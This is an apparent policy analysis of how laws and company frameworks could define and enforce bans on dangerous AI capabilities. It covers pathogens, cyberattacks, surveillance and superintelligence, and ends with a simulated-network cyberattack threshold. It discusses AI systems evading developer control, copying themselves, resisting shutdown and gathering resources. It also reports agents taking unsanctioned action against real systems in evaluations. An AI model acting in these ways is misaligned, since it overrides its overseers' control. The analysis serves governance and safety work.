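Most AI help with biology has large benefits and little connection with weapons, so broad access with safeguards is reasonable. A ban is more suitable for step-by-step help with making a pathogen more dangerous, because such help is much narrower, very few people need it, and a single failure might kill millions. Developers can enforce the ban by training models to refuse and by monitoring requests. Some advanced work on vaccines and drugs falls between the two, so access can be limited to the small number of laboratories that need it.

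Finding a software flaw can help both attackers and defenders, but defenders can fix the flaws they find, and societies recover from most cyberattacks. These facts favour limiting access to the capability over banning it. The law can still ban harmful use, because the owner's permission distinguishes a security test from a break-in more clearly than any feature of the software does.

For surveillance, vetting users doesn't help when the user to fear is the government, and the police and courts that would normally deal with misuse may answer to the same rulers. But the harmful use, continuously identifying likely opponents across the whole population, is fairly distinct from searching for a named suspect with a judge's permission. Allowing only the second would keep most of the benefit a government could claim for the first, so a ban on mass identification could be as narrow as the ban on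 blinding lasers. It would need to take effect while courts and legislatures can still inspect the government's contracts, databases and software, since a dictatorship would not allow that.

A country can also refuse to supply such systems to governments abroad. Anderljung and Hazell mention proposals for democracies to coordinate export controls, after Chinese authorities used facial and voice recognition to persecute the Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Controls on complete systems and the cloud services that run them would be more useful than controls on recognition software alone, much of which is already public.

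| Capability | Measure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogens: general help with biology and medicine | Required safeguards | The benefits are large, and blocking a few dangerous requests costs most users little |
| Pathogens: advanced vaccine and drug design that could also strengthen a pathogen | Limited access, with no downloadable weights | The same work serves both purposes, and few enough laboratories need it for a developer to vet them |
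| Pathogens: step-by-step help with making one more dangerous | Ban, with an exception for a few approved defensive laboratories | One failure could be irreversible, defences are slow, and few people lose a benefit |
| Cyberattack: code review and patching | Required safeguards | Defenders need this help widely, including in small organisations |
| Cyberattack: writing working exploits and planning whole attacks | Limited access, with no downloadable weights until a review finds that defences have caught up | Defenders gain as much as attackers if they get it first and make the repairs |
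| Cyberattack: using AI to break into a system without its owner's permission | Ban | Permission separates the harmful use from the beneficial one |
| Surveillance: searching for a named suspect | Licence from a judge for each search | The benefit is real, and an independent court can check each case |
| Surveillance: continuously identifying likely opponents across a whole population | Ban, including on exports | Narrower searches keep most of the benefit, and later remedies may depend on the abuser |

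## Defining in law what is forbidden

A ban on step-by-step help with making a pathogen more dangerous gives officials a goal, but it is not yet a law. A prosecutor would have to prove that a particular model gives such help, and the developer would have to know beforehand what the limit is. Legislators can define what they forbid by the outcome it leads to, by what a system can do, or by a precursor, which is something measurable that normally comes before the dangerous capability, such as a large amount of computing power used in training.

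### Three ways to word the same rule

The table words a rule on each of the three example capabilities in all three ways.

| Example | By outcome | By capability | By precursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with making pathogens | No developer may contribute to an outbreak that kills more than 50 people | No model may enable a novice to complete laboratory tasks that stand in for making a virus | No developer may train a model on listed data about how viruses infect people |
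| Autonomous cyberattack | No developer may contribute to a regional blackout | No model may take over a simulated company network unaided | No developer may train a model with more than a set amount of computing power |
| Surveillance of a whole population | No government may use AI to make organised opposition impossible | No system may track every resident across cameras, phones and payments | No agency may join those records in one database |

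The wording of a prohibition affects who enforces it and when. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, match each type of prohibition to the enforcement it implies. If the law forbids a capability, evaluators have to test for it in advance. If the law forbids a use, regulators or the police have to watch what people do. If the law forbids an outcome, enforcement relies on incident reports and liability, which come after the harm.

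A rule on outcomes covers every way of causing the harm, including ways nobody has thought of, and courts already know how to count deaths and losses. Rules on precursors take effect earliest and are the easiest to check. An auditor can look for a database that joins everyone's records, whether or not anyone has abused it. But a ban on such databases would also stop a health ministry from studying how an epidemic moves through a city.

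Legislators usually choose training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in training, as the precursor for AI. A developer has to plan it before training starts, and outsiders can estimate it. Ten thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would take about 29 days to reach 10^25 operations, a threshold in the EU AI Act, and about 290 days to reach 10^26, the threshold in California's SB 53. An inspector who knows how many chips a data centre holds and how long they ran can check a developer's compute claim without examining the model.

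However, the same amount of compute produces more capable models every year. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability each year, an ability that once took 10^25 operations would take 10^24 after a little over three years. OpenAI's o1-mini was an example of this problem in 2024.

### Why a ban on extinction comes too late

Some proposals would ban any AI that could lead to human extinction. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* argues that such a rule cannot take effect until after extinction, when nobody is left to enforce it, and that the law should instead forbid the specific features that make extinction possible.

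A law could ban creating a risk of extinction, just as dangerous driving is a crime even if the driver hits nobody, but courts would have trouble judging that risk. They can judge dangerous driving because they have seen thousands of crashes, and they have no record of extinctions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a book arguing that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone, and other experts who put the chance at about 10%. Many researchers think the chance is negligible. Because experts disagree this much, whichever side had to prove the size of the risk would lose.

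The lawyer also objects to vague wording. Ordinary law can be vague because society survives a wrong verdict. Companies that face only fines will also work up to the limit, as multinationals do when they avoid tax, and she thinks we cannot accept a ban that companies avoid 80% of the time. She recommends precise thresholds with strict liability, under which a developer is liable without proof of intent or carelessness. Her examples are thresholds for autonomous replication, the ability to gather resources at scale, and systematic deception.

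Strict liability works better with fines than with long prison sentences. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), a man was charged with possessing an unregistered rifle that could fire automatically, an offence that carried up to ten years in prison. The US Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew the rifle could do this. An AI developer could likewise argue that it didn't know what its model could do, which would give it a reason not to find out. Legislators can remove that incentive by making it an offence to run an untested model.

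### What nuclear inspectors measure

The lawyer cites nuclear arms control as an example of good drafting, describing it as a set of bans on measurable precursors, including 8 kg of plutonium and 25 kg of highly enriched uranium. The quantities are real, but the treaties do not ban holding them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, calls them "significant quantities", meaning the approximate amounts of material at which it cannot exclude the possibility that someone could make a nuclear explosive. The uranium figure is for the isotope uranium-235 alone, so it corresponds to about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, or 125 kg enriched to 20%.

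A country may legally own much more than one significant quantity of nuclear material. Japan has over 40 tonnes of plutonium, more than 5,000 significant quantities, all under IAEA safeguards. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids countries without nuclear weapons from making or acquiring them, but does not limit how much material they may own. Inspectors use significant quantities to decide how much missing material they must be able to detect. They also set deadlines for detecting a loss, about a month for fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium and about a year for low-enriched uranium.

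Her other examples need similar qualification. The limit on missiles that can carry 500 kg for 300 km comes from the Missile Technology Control Regime, which is an informal arrangement among exporting countries, not a treaty. The treaty that bans all nuclear test explosions has never entered into force.

The actual nuclear arrangement is a better model for AI than the one she describes. It combines a general ban on weapons with a numerical threshold for inspections. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer that passed 10^25 operations would have to admit evaluators but would not have committed a crime. The threshold does not have to be perfect. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, less than the IAEA's "significant quantity", yet inspectors can still use the IAEA's figure as a rough guide to what to look for.

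The comparison with AI fails in two ways. A bomb will always need kilograms of fissile material, but the amount of compute a dangerous model needs keeps falling. A model, unlike plutonium, can also be copied over the internet.

### Death counts in California and New York

California's SB 53 uses all three kinds of wording. Its compute threshold determines which models count as frontier models. It then defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also have one of several listed causes:

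- The model gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage such a risk and to report serious safety incidents, but it does not ban models that pose the risk. New York's RAISE Act has used the same figures since it was amended in 2026. The version the legislature passed in 2025 set the minimum at 100 people and forbade developers to deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act follows California's law closely and has no such prohibition.

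The single-incident rule leaves a gap. If a model helped 30 unconnected attackers kill 40 people each, 1,200 people would die without any incident reaching the threshold. According to Schwab and colleagues, Gomez and others compared SB 53 with the EU AI Act and found no mechanism for adding up related incidents that fall below the threshold, no duty to report near misses, and no way to escalate a case on the grounds that the harm would be irreversible. The last omission matters most for lock-in, where the first sign of trouble may injure nobody.

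### Prohibited practices and systemic risk in the EU

The EU AI Act has a short list of bans and a separate, much wider concept of risk. Article 5 forbids practices such as social scoring, harmful manipulation, predicting crimes from personality alone, and building face databases by scraping images indiscriminately. It also bars police from identifying people in public in real time by their faces or other biometric features, except for purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack.

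Article 5 therefore covers some surveillance that SB 53 does not. But police can still analyse recordings afterwards under less strict rules, and the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A government that wanted to identify its opponents would probably claim the national security exemption. The lawyer also points out that Article 5 bans only selling, supplying or using a forbidden system, so it does not stop a company from building one internally.

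The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. This includes harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, which is broad enough to cover lock-in. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has the capabilities that create such a risk. The model's developer must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but the Act does not automatically forbid the model.

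### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further, permanently banning building or deploying superintelligence in the United States, with up to 20 years in prison for violators (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). It would also pause work on any system trained with at least 10^25 operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

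The bill's definition of superintelligence changed in the weeks before Sanders and Casar introduced it. On 3 September, Sanders's office described the bill as "forthcoming" in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Sanders and Casar's summary at that point, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. A statement from Sanders's office the same day, quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*, referred instead to systems that "surpass human intelligence". The 23 September release, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, uses "exceeds" and "most domains". Stan's account of the bill text agrees with the later release, describing a system that exceeds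 human performance in most domains or tasks.

These differences could decide whether a system is legal. Suppose a court recognises ten domains, and a system is better than people in three, equal to them in four and worse in three. A ban on systems that "match or exceed" humans in most domains would cover it, because it does so in seven, but a ban on systems that "exceed" humans in most domains would not, because it does so in only three. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* defines superintelligence even more narrowly, as AI that is smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, so a system that failed at a single task would fall outside the definition.

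LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, a summary of a 2025 Senate bill that uses the lower standard, describes a programme to assess systems that might match or exceed human cognition across most domains. "Match or exceed" makes sense for assessment, because a government should start examining systems before they reach the level it intends to ban.

The 3 September summary also covered systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach the forbidden level. Without such a phrase, a developer could stop training just short of the limit and let customers modify the system to reach it. A court would still need to know what counts as easy. A legislature could, for example, define it as any modification that takes less than 1% of the original training compute.

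The second part of the definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. It applies before anyone has died, and it covers loss of control, which a death count would not measure. The early summary also included "undermining" the government, but the release does not. That is an improvement, since an official could accuse almost any chatbot that criticizes the government of undermining it.

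The bill also covers what it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that these include the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans or to modify the system's own functions. Roll Call describes the bill as banning systems that display them, whereas Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. Any system that can write fiction can write a convincing lie, so a ban on the capacity to deceive would cover most chatbots. It would be sensible, however, to treat that capacity as a reason for closer inspection.

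### Which laws cover which outcomes

On 4 December 2026, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published a proposal called the *AI Threat Prevention Act*. According to the summary, it would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys systems that could enable cyberattacks, help build chemical or biological weapons, or evade human control, and would ban "the most dangerous ones outright". Testing before use is stricter than testing before release, because developers often use their models internally for months before releasing them. "Most dangerous" would be a poor legal standard on its own, because some system is always the most dangerous, however safe it is. The ban therefore needs a fixed level of danger.

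The table compares the proposals and the laws already discussed. For the AI Threat Prevention Act, it uses the dangers that the summary names.

| Law or proposal | What it does | Extinction | Mass death | Lock-in | Slow disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Requires developers to manage and report risks | Yes, from a listed cause | Yes, if one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people | Only if taking power does that much harm in one incident | No |
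| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Bans listed practices | No | No | Some surveillance tools, outside national security | No |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Requires developers to test and reduce risks | Yes | Yes | Arguably, as harm to rights or society | Arguably, for the same reason |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bans superintelligence and pauses advanced AI | Yes | Yes, if the system is superintelligent or has a precursor characteristic | Yes, if an AI system could overthrow the government, but not if the government entrenches itself with permitted AI | Only if it depends on superintelligence |
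| AI Threat Prevention Act | Requires tests and bans the most dangerous systems | If it comes from a named danger | If it comes from a named danger | Not named | Not named |

Only the EU's concept of systemic risk plausibly covers all four outcomes, but its wording is too general to support a criminal charge. The laws with precise figures cover mass death best, because deaths are easy to count.

### Banning superintelligence by definition

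The argument for a ban is strongest if nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, makes this case in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. He writes that nuclear weapons stay under human command, whereas a superintelligent system could improve and copy itself and resist being shut down. He joined more than 800 prominent figures in calling for a ban until scientists agree that superintelligence can be safe and the public consents. He also thinks all governments could in principle agree to a ban, since no state benefits from a technology that nobody can control.

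A ban defined by general ability also covers dangers that its drafters did not foresee, which a list of forbidden capabilities would miss. Such a ban could still leave society most of the benefits of AI. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he hopes the technology will lead to medical breakthroughs. A specialised system for designing drugs could stay legal because it would be worse than people at nearly everything else.

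That example shows that general ability is only a rough guide to danger. A specialised system that designed lethal viruses would also be worse than people at nearly everything else, so the limit on general ability would not cover it. The limit would apply to a system that beat people at most intellectual tasks, even if it ran on a closed network under close supervision.

Whether an AI exceeds humans is also hard to establish. The latest models outscore human experts on a written test of virology, yet the models of mid-2025 did not clearly help novices in a laboratory. The answer for virology therefore depends on whether the domain means answering questions or doing experiments. "Human" is just as unclear, since it could mean the average adult, a typical professional or the best expert alive, and AI may surpass one of these many years before another. Because developers could face 20 years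 in prison, a US court might strike down the definition for not giving them fair warning of what is forbidden.

Casar said that some people, including in the tech industry, also oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reports that Sanders compares such an agreement to Reagan's nuclear treaty with Gorbachev, and that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind support the bill. The bill is unlikely to pass Congress. The Alliance for Secure AI, which also worries about superintelligence, credited the two lawmakers with taking the threat seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary".

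President Trump has told his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. A statute that banned superintelligence without defining it could then seem to cover ordinary AI such as spam filters.

On balance, the definition suits the general rule in a treaty or statute better than it suits a criminal offence. A ban on superintelligence could pair a general rule with detailed schedules, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. Governments could agree not to build systems they cannot control, and attach penalties to specific precursors that a developer can test for.

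### Countries without a frontier developer

Most governments have no frontier developer on their territory to regulate. Schwab and colleagues studied nineteen such jurisdictions, including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom, together with the EU. Five researchers examined laws, guidance and strategies adopted or published by 30 July 2026, and recorded whether or not each jurisdiction had a rule.

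Only 22% of the provisions reviewed were in binding law. Three quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI, and the careful definitions were mostly in guidance and strategies, where they have the least legal effect. Prohibitions addressed uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction imposed a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models.

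Schwab and colleagues conclude that enforcement therefore begins only after harm has occurred. That is a serious problem for pathogens, because the first forbidden use might be the attack itself. It is less of a problem for surveillance, where a regulator or court can stop a government's programme in its first year, before it has silenced the opposition. Rules on use are also the easiest for these countries to enforce, since they cannot inspect training in California or China. They could still ban the sale of models that have not passed an independent test.

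The international debate on red lines focuses more on what AI systems can do. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent figures, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree on limits by the end of 2026. Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close gaps in their own laws before governments agree on which capabilities to prohibit.

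Mass surveillance has an uncertain place in this debate. The call's organisers include it among their examples, and UNESCO's member states rejected it in a non-binding recommendation in 2021. But Schwab and colleagues automatically included instruments in their study for only two risks, loss of control and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, because they considered these inherent to advanced general-purpose AI. They also excluded defence and national security laws, many of which are unpublished. An agreement on the capabilities of advanced models would probably omit surveillance, because a government can watch its population by combining cameras, databases and ordinary recognition software, without using any single model that an evaluator would consider dangerous.

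### Redrafting a vague ban

According to the release for the Sanders and Casar bill, nobody may develop or deploy an AI that "has sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity". No test can directly show that an AI has such capabilities, so the version below replaces this criterion with abilities that a system would probably need to escape human control.

1. This section applies to any AI system trained with more than 10^25 operations, counting later modifications. It also applies to any other system that the regulator designates because it does as well on the scheduled tests.
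2. Nobody may operate such a system outside an approved test facility until an independent evaluator has tested it for the following capabilities: (a) copying itself to computers that its operator does not control, and continuing to run there; (b) preventing an authorised person from shutting it down; (c) obtaining the money or computing power to keep itself running without human help.
3. A system has a listed capability if it passes the scheduled test at the scheduled rate with its safeguards switched off. The evaluator may first retrain it, using up to 1% of its original training compute.
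4. A developer that learns that its system has a listed capability must stop operating it within 24 hours. Within 60 days, it must remove the capability or destroy the weights, except for copies that the regulator approves for safety research.
5. Operating an untested system is an offence, whatever the test would have shown. A court may impose a fine without proof of intent, but may imprison only someone who knew that the system was untested or had a listed capability.

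A developer can tell whether this clause applies, and a prosecutor can prove a breach with training records and test results. Because the developer has a duty to test, it gains nothing by remaining ignorant and cannot rely on the defence in *Staples*. The regulator can also designate efficient models that stay below the compute threshold.

The clause would also forbid systems that pose no threat to humanity, such as a program that can rent its own servers, which may be useful to a small business. It might already cover some existing systems. According to Schwab and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people nineteen times in ten evaluation runs. Legislators would have to decide whether to ban such systems or set the scheduled rates high enough to allow them.

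The greatest loss in the redraft is scope. The original sentence covered any way of disempowering humanity, while the redraft covers only the listed abilities, which a dangerous system might not need. Several permitted systems might also do together what none could do alone. The release mentioned overthrowing the federal government, but a general who used obedient AI to seize power would not breach the redraft, because his systems would shut down whenever he told them to.

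A ban on AI systems that copy themselves or resist shutdown would not prevent slow disempowerment, because firms and ministries could still replace nearly all their staff with systems that do neither. A legislature that wants to prevent this needs separate rules, such as an annual review of how far ministries depend on AI.

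## Setting thresholds that a test can check

The redrafted ban on systems that could escape human control leaves it to a schedule to specify which tests a developer must run and how often a model must pass one before it legally counts as having the capability. Those details determine which models are legal. To fill them in, a regulator has to decide how much risk to accept and then find a measurable sign that a model exceeds that level.

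### From acceptable risk to a testable capability

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of limit. A risk threshold limits how likely a harm may become. For example, an AI system must not raise the yearly chance of a successful pathogen attack by more than one in a thousand. US aviation rules use a risk threshold under which a failure that prevents safe flight and landing may happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. A capability threshold is an ability that makes extra safeguards necessary once a system has it, such as being able to guide a novice through making a virus. AI companies have mostly used capability thresholds.

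Risk thresholds are better in principle because they describe what people care about. They also make it harder for a company to decide what is acceptable after seeing its results. But nobody can estimate the risks of AI reliably, and a company that has to stay below a number has a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the risk threshold first, using it to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding about a particular model. US nuclear regulators do something similar when they decide which safety measures are adequate. Training compute would only identify models worth testing.

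A capability threshold can be calculated from a risk threshold, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose a government will accept at most an extra 0.1% chance per year of a successful pathogen attack. Its experts think that five groups a year make a serious attempt, and that each has a 0.01% chance of success without AI. If P is each group's chance of success with AI, the added risk is about 5 × (P − 0.01%), which reaches the limit when P is 0.03%. A model therefore reaches the capability threshold if it triples an attacker's chance of success. If twenty groups a year make an attempt, P can rise only to 0.015%, so a model reaches the threshold if it makes success 1.5 times as likely.

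Evaluators might be able to test for the first of these thresholds but not the second. The laboratory trial with novices would probably have detected a tripling of the odds of success, but it was too small to detect a doubling reliably, let alone a 1.5-fold increase. The trial also took eight weeks, while developers now release new models every few months. A regulator can pay for a larger trial, or replace laboratory work with a quicker test and leave a wide safety margin. If neither is possible, it should admit that it cannot enforce its chosen limit through testing.

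Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. That is sensible while a guess about the number of attackers can halve or double the permitted increase in P. Writing the risk threshold down is still useful because, if the experts later conclude that twenty groups are attempting an attack rather than five, everyone can see that the capability threshold has to change.

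### Choosing what to watch for

No regulator can write a threshold for every capability. Holden Karnofsky, in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), gives criteria for choosing "tripwires", meaning capabilities that warn a developer to have strong safeguards in place:

1. There is a plausible account of how an AI system with the capability could cause harm.
2. Reducing the risk could require demanding safeguards. If the safeguards are easy, developers can simply adopt them now.
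3. Without safeguards, the damage could be very great.
4. The description is specific enough to guide the design of a hard test.
5. The capability might appear fairly soon.

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, start instead with the risks no developer should accept. They consider how severe the harm would be, how relevant it is to current capabilities, whether it would be irreversible and whether it would unfold quickly.

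Help with making pathogens scores high on both lists. A lasting dictatorship built on surveillance is severe and irreversible, but it takes years to establish. It could still count as intolerable if an assessor weighs the four Berkeley criteria against each other, but not if a risk has to meet all four. A regulator who borrows the list should therefore say which way to use it. A short timescale matters because it leaves no time to respond, so a slow process that people cannot stop once they notice it is just as dangerous.

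### What the companies have committed to

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks the risks the company considers most serious. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* gives five conditions for tracking a risk: it should be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". Net new means that people could not already cause the harm without frontier AI. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

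The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that a risk has to meet all five conditions. Three areas do: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two levels. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development.

The other leading companies use different tests, or none. The table summarises the wording on cyberattack that Anterola and colleagues compared in July 2026.

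| Company and document | What triggers the threshold | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High level (April 2025) | The model automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice | Capability |
| OpenAI, Critical level (April 2025) | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal | Capability |
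| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Added harm |
| Anthropic (February 2026) | No threshold | Nothing |

Google DeepMind's wording is the closest to a risk threshold and the hardest to test, since an evaluator cannot observe expected harm and the company does not say how much counts as severe. OpenAI's wording describes things a model either can or cannot do. A model that automates the discovery of software flaws could therefore reach OpenAI's High level but stay below Google DeepMind's threshold. If only a few vetted defenders had access to it, it might add almost no expected harm.

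Anthropic acknowledged in its earlier policy that cyber capabilities could pose serious risks, but said the right threshold was not yet clear. The February 2026 version dropped the category. Anthropic still tests for these capabilities, but has not committed to act on any result. Two months later it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's hacking skill, so a company can evidently act without a threshold. But nobody outside Anthropic could have predicted the decision, or pointed to a broken promise if it had released the model.

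OpenAI's levels still leave a lot to judgement, including how many systems count as "many". On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, citing internal evaluations and expert views. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached it. "Cannot rule out" is a good standard for starting precautions because it stops a developer from carrying on as normal while the evidence is incomplete, and in this case it gave OpenAI an extra 25 days.

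It is much less clear what a developer has to do after a model crosses a threshold. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the framework for requiring only that safeguards at the High level "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, without specifying how much assurance is enough. An auditor could confirm that a model had reached that level but be unable to tell whether the developer had met its duty.

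The thresholds may also change soon. In August OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed thresholds first set out there, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It was still using the existing framework when it classified Astra on 1 September. There are good reasons to revise the document, since much of it dates from 2023, but a threshold does little to constrain a company that can redefine it when its own model reaches it. Crossing a threshold is also expensive, which gives the company another reason to redefine it. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

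*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in other industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices found across the twelve would have scored 52%. Hardly any company gave a figure for the risk it was willing to accept, or specified the capabilities at which it would pause development.

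An earlier count by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, looks more favourable. Anterola and colleagues report that METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve safety policies it examined, and conditions for halting development in eight. The two results are compatible, because a policy can contain a halting condition that is too vague to apply. The scoring predates Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026. The scoring's most important finding for a regulator is the missing figure for acceptable risk, because without one nobody can tell whether a company's capability thresholds are strict enough.

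### How slow lock-in escapes the conditions

Suppose a government spends fifteen years handing over its police, courts and tax offices to AI systems, until citizens have no practical way to replace that government. This harm is plausible and would be net new, but it might fail OpenAI's severity test, because it could happen without any deaths and while the economy grew.

The condition "instantaneous or irremediable" can cover slow lock-in, because a harm has to be only one of the two and a completed lock-in is irremediable. But each year's changes are small and still reversible, so an assessor who looked only at the latest change would find a harm that was neither sudden nor permanent. The condition covers slow lock-in only if the assessor asks where the changes are leading.

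A bigger obstacle is that some risks are hard to measure. No benchmark shows whether citizens could still remove their government. The Decoder reports that OpenAI places less well understood risks, such as autonomous replication, in separate "Research Categories" and is developing tests for them. But a risk without a threshold does not trigger the duties that come with the High and Critical levels. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that the framework applies only to specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong.

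In OpenAI's defence, a threshold that nobody can measure is hard to enforce and easy to abuse, which is a good reason not to attach a criminal penalty to it. But the difficulty of measuring a risk doesn't justify leaving it out altogether, because that difficulty doesn't affect how large the risk is.

A slow risk can lose priority in a company's safety framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report that the April 2025 revision of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit Californian and European requirements. This document has entries for harmful manipulation and loss of control. Legislators can therefore get a company to address a risk that does not meet the company's own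 conditions, although OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach.

Evaluators could make some of these risks easier to measure. For surveillance, they might create records for an invented city of 100,000 people, including 100 who are secretly organising a protest, and count how many of them a system identifies before the protest. A system could cross the threshold by identifying at least half of the organisers with no more than 1,000 false alarms. This test would measure the ability to find opponents but not the risk of lock-in, which also depends on whether soldiers and officials can refuse orders. For a gradual loss of human influence, evaluators would have to test institutions instead of models, as in the annual review of ministries.

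### A simulated attack as a threshold

Anterola and colleagues propose a cyber threshold that is much easier to check than the companies' wording. Evaluators place a model in a simulated corporate network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. They allow it 100 million tokens, the small units of text a model reads and writes. They use the same supporting software every time and fix the number of runs in advance. A model that completes the attack reaches the lowest of several proposed thresholds and needs stronger safeguards.

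| Model | Release | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 (with 10 million tokens) | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | about 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

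Anterola and colleagues set the threshold at "any complete attack" rather than a percentage because a yes-or-no result is harder to dispute. This threshold also marks a real change, since no model had completed the attack before 2026. OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute had separately concluded that the first models to complete it were significantly more dangerous.

The threshold departs from the order that Koessler and colleagues recommend, because it is not based on the paper's estimates of expected harm. A regulator who adopted it would not know how much risk they were accepting, because nobody has worked out what level of risk a first complete attack corresponds to.

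The token budget matters as much as the number of steps. Raising it from 10 million to 100 million tokens improves models' performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails every run at 100 million might therefore succeed at a billion, which a government's hackers could afford. Evaluators could run the test at several budgets and estimate the success rate at the largest budget a serious attacker would use.

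The supporting software can change a score just as much. CyberGym tests whether models can reproduce real software flaws. The best success rate on its full set of 1,507 tasks is about 20%, but GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% on a subset of them in OpenAI's own set-up. A law that named the benchmark without specifying the tasks and the software would let a developer choose between very different results.

This threshold also gives little warning. Claude Opus 4.6 had not completed the attack in February, but two other models completed it in April. A second, lower threshold at an average of 16 steps would have given a regulator about two months to prepare. The average number of steps is only a rough guide, since GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both averaged 22, yet Mythos Preview completed the attack three times as often.

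The strongest models have already crossed the lowest threshold, so deciding where to put the next ones is more pressing. Anterola and colleagues suggest one threshold for finding software flaws without human help and another for breaking into well-defended targets. They think AI has already crossed the first for open-source software, where one automated system has found 203 confirmed, previously unknown flaws. They do not propose a figure for the second.

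### How often the test would be wrong

The formal version of the rule is meant to stop the outcome from depending on a single lucky run. Evaluators calculate a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard range for the true success rate given the results, and the model reaches the threshold if the lower end is above zero. For one success in n runs, the lower end is

1 − 0.975^(1/n)

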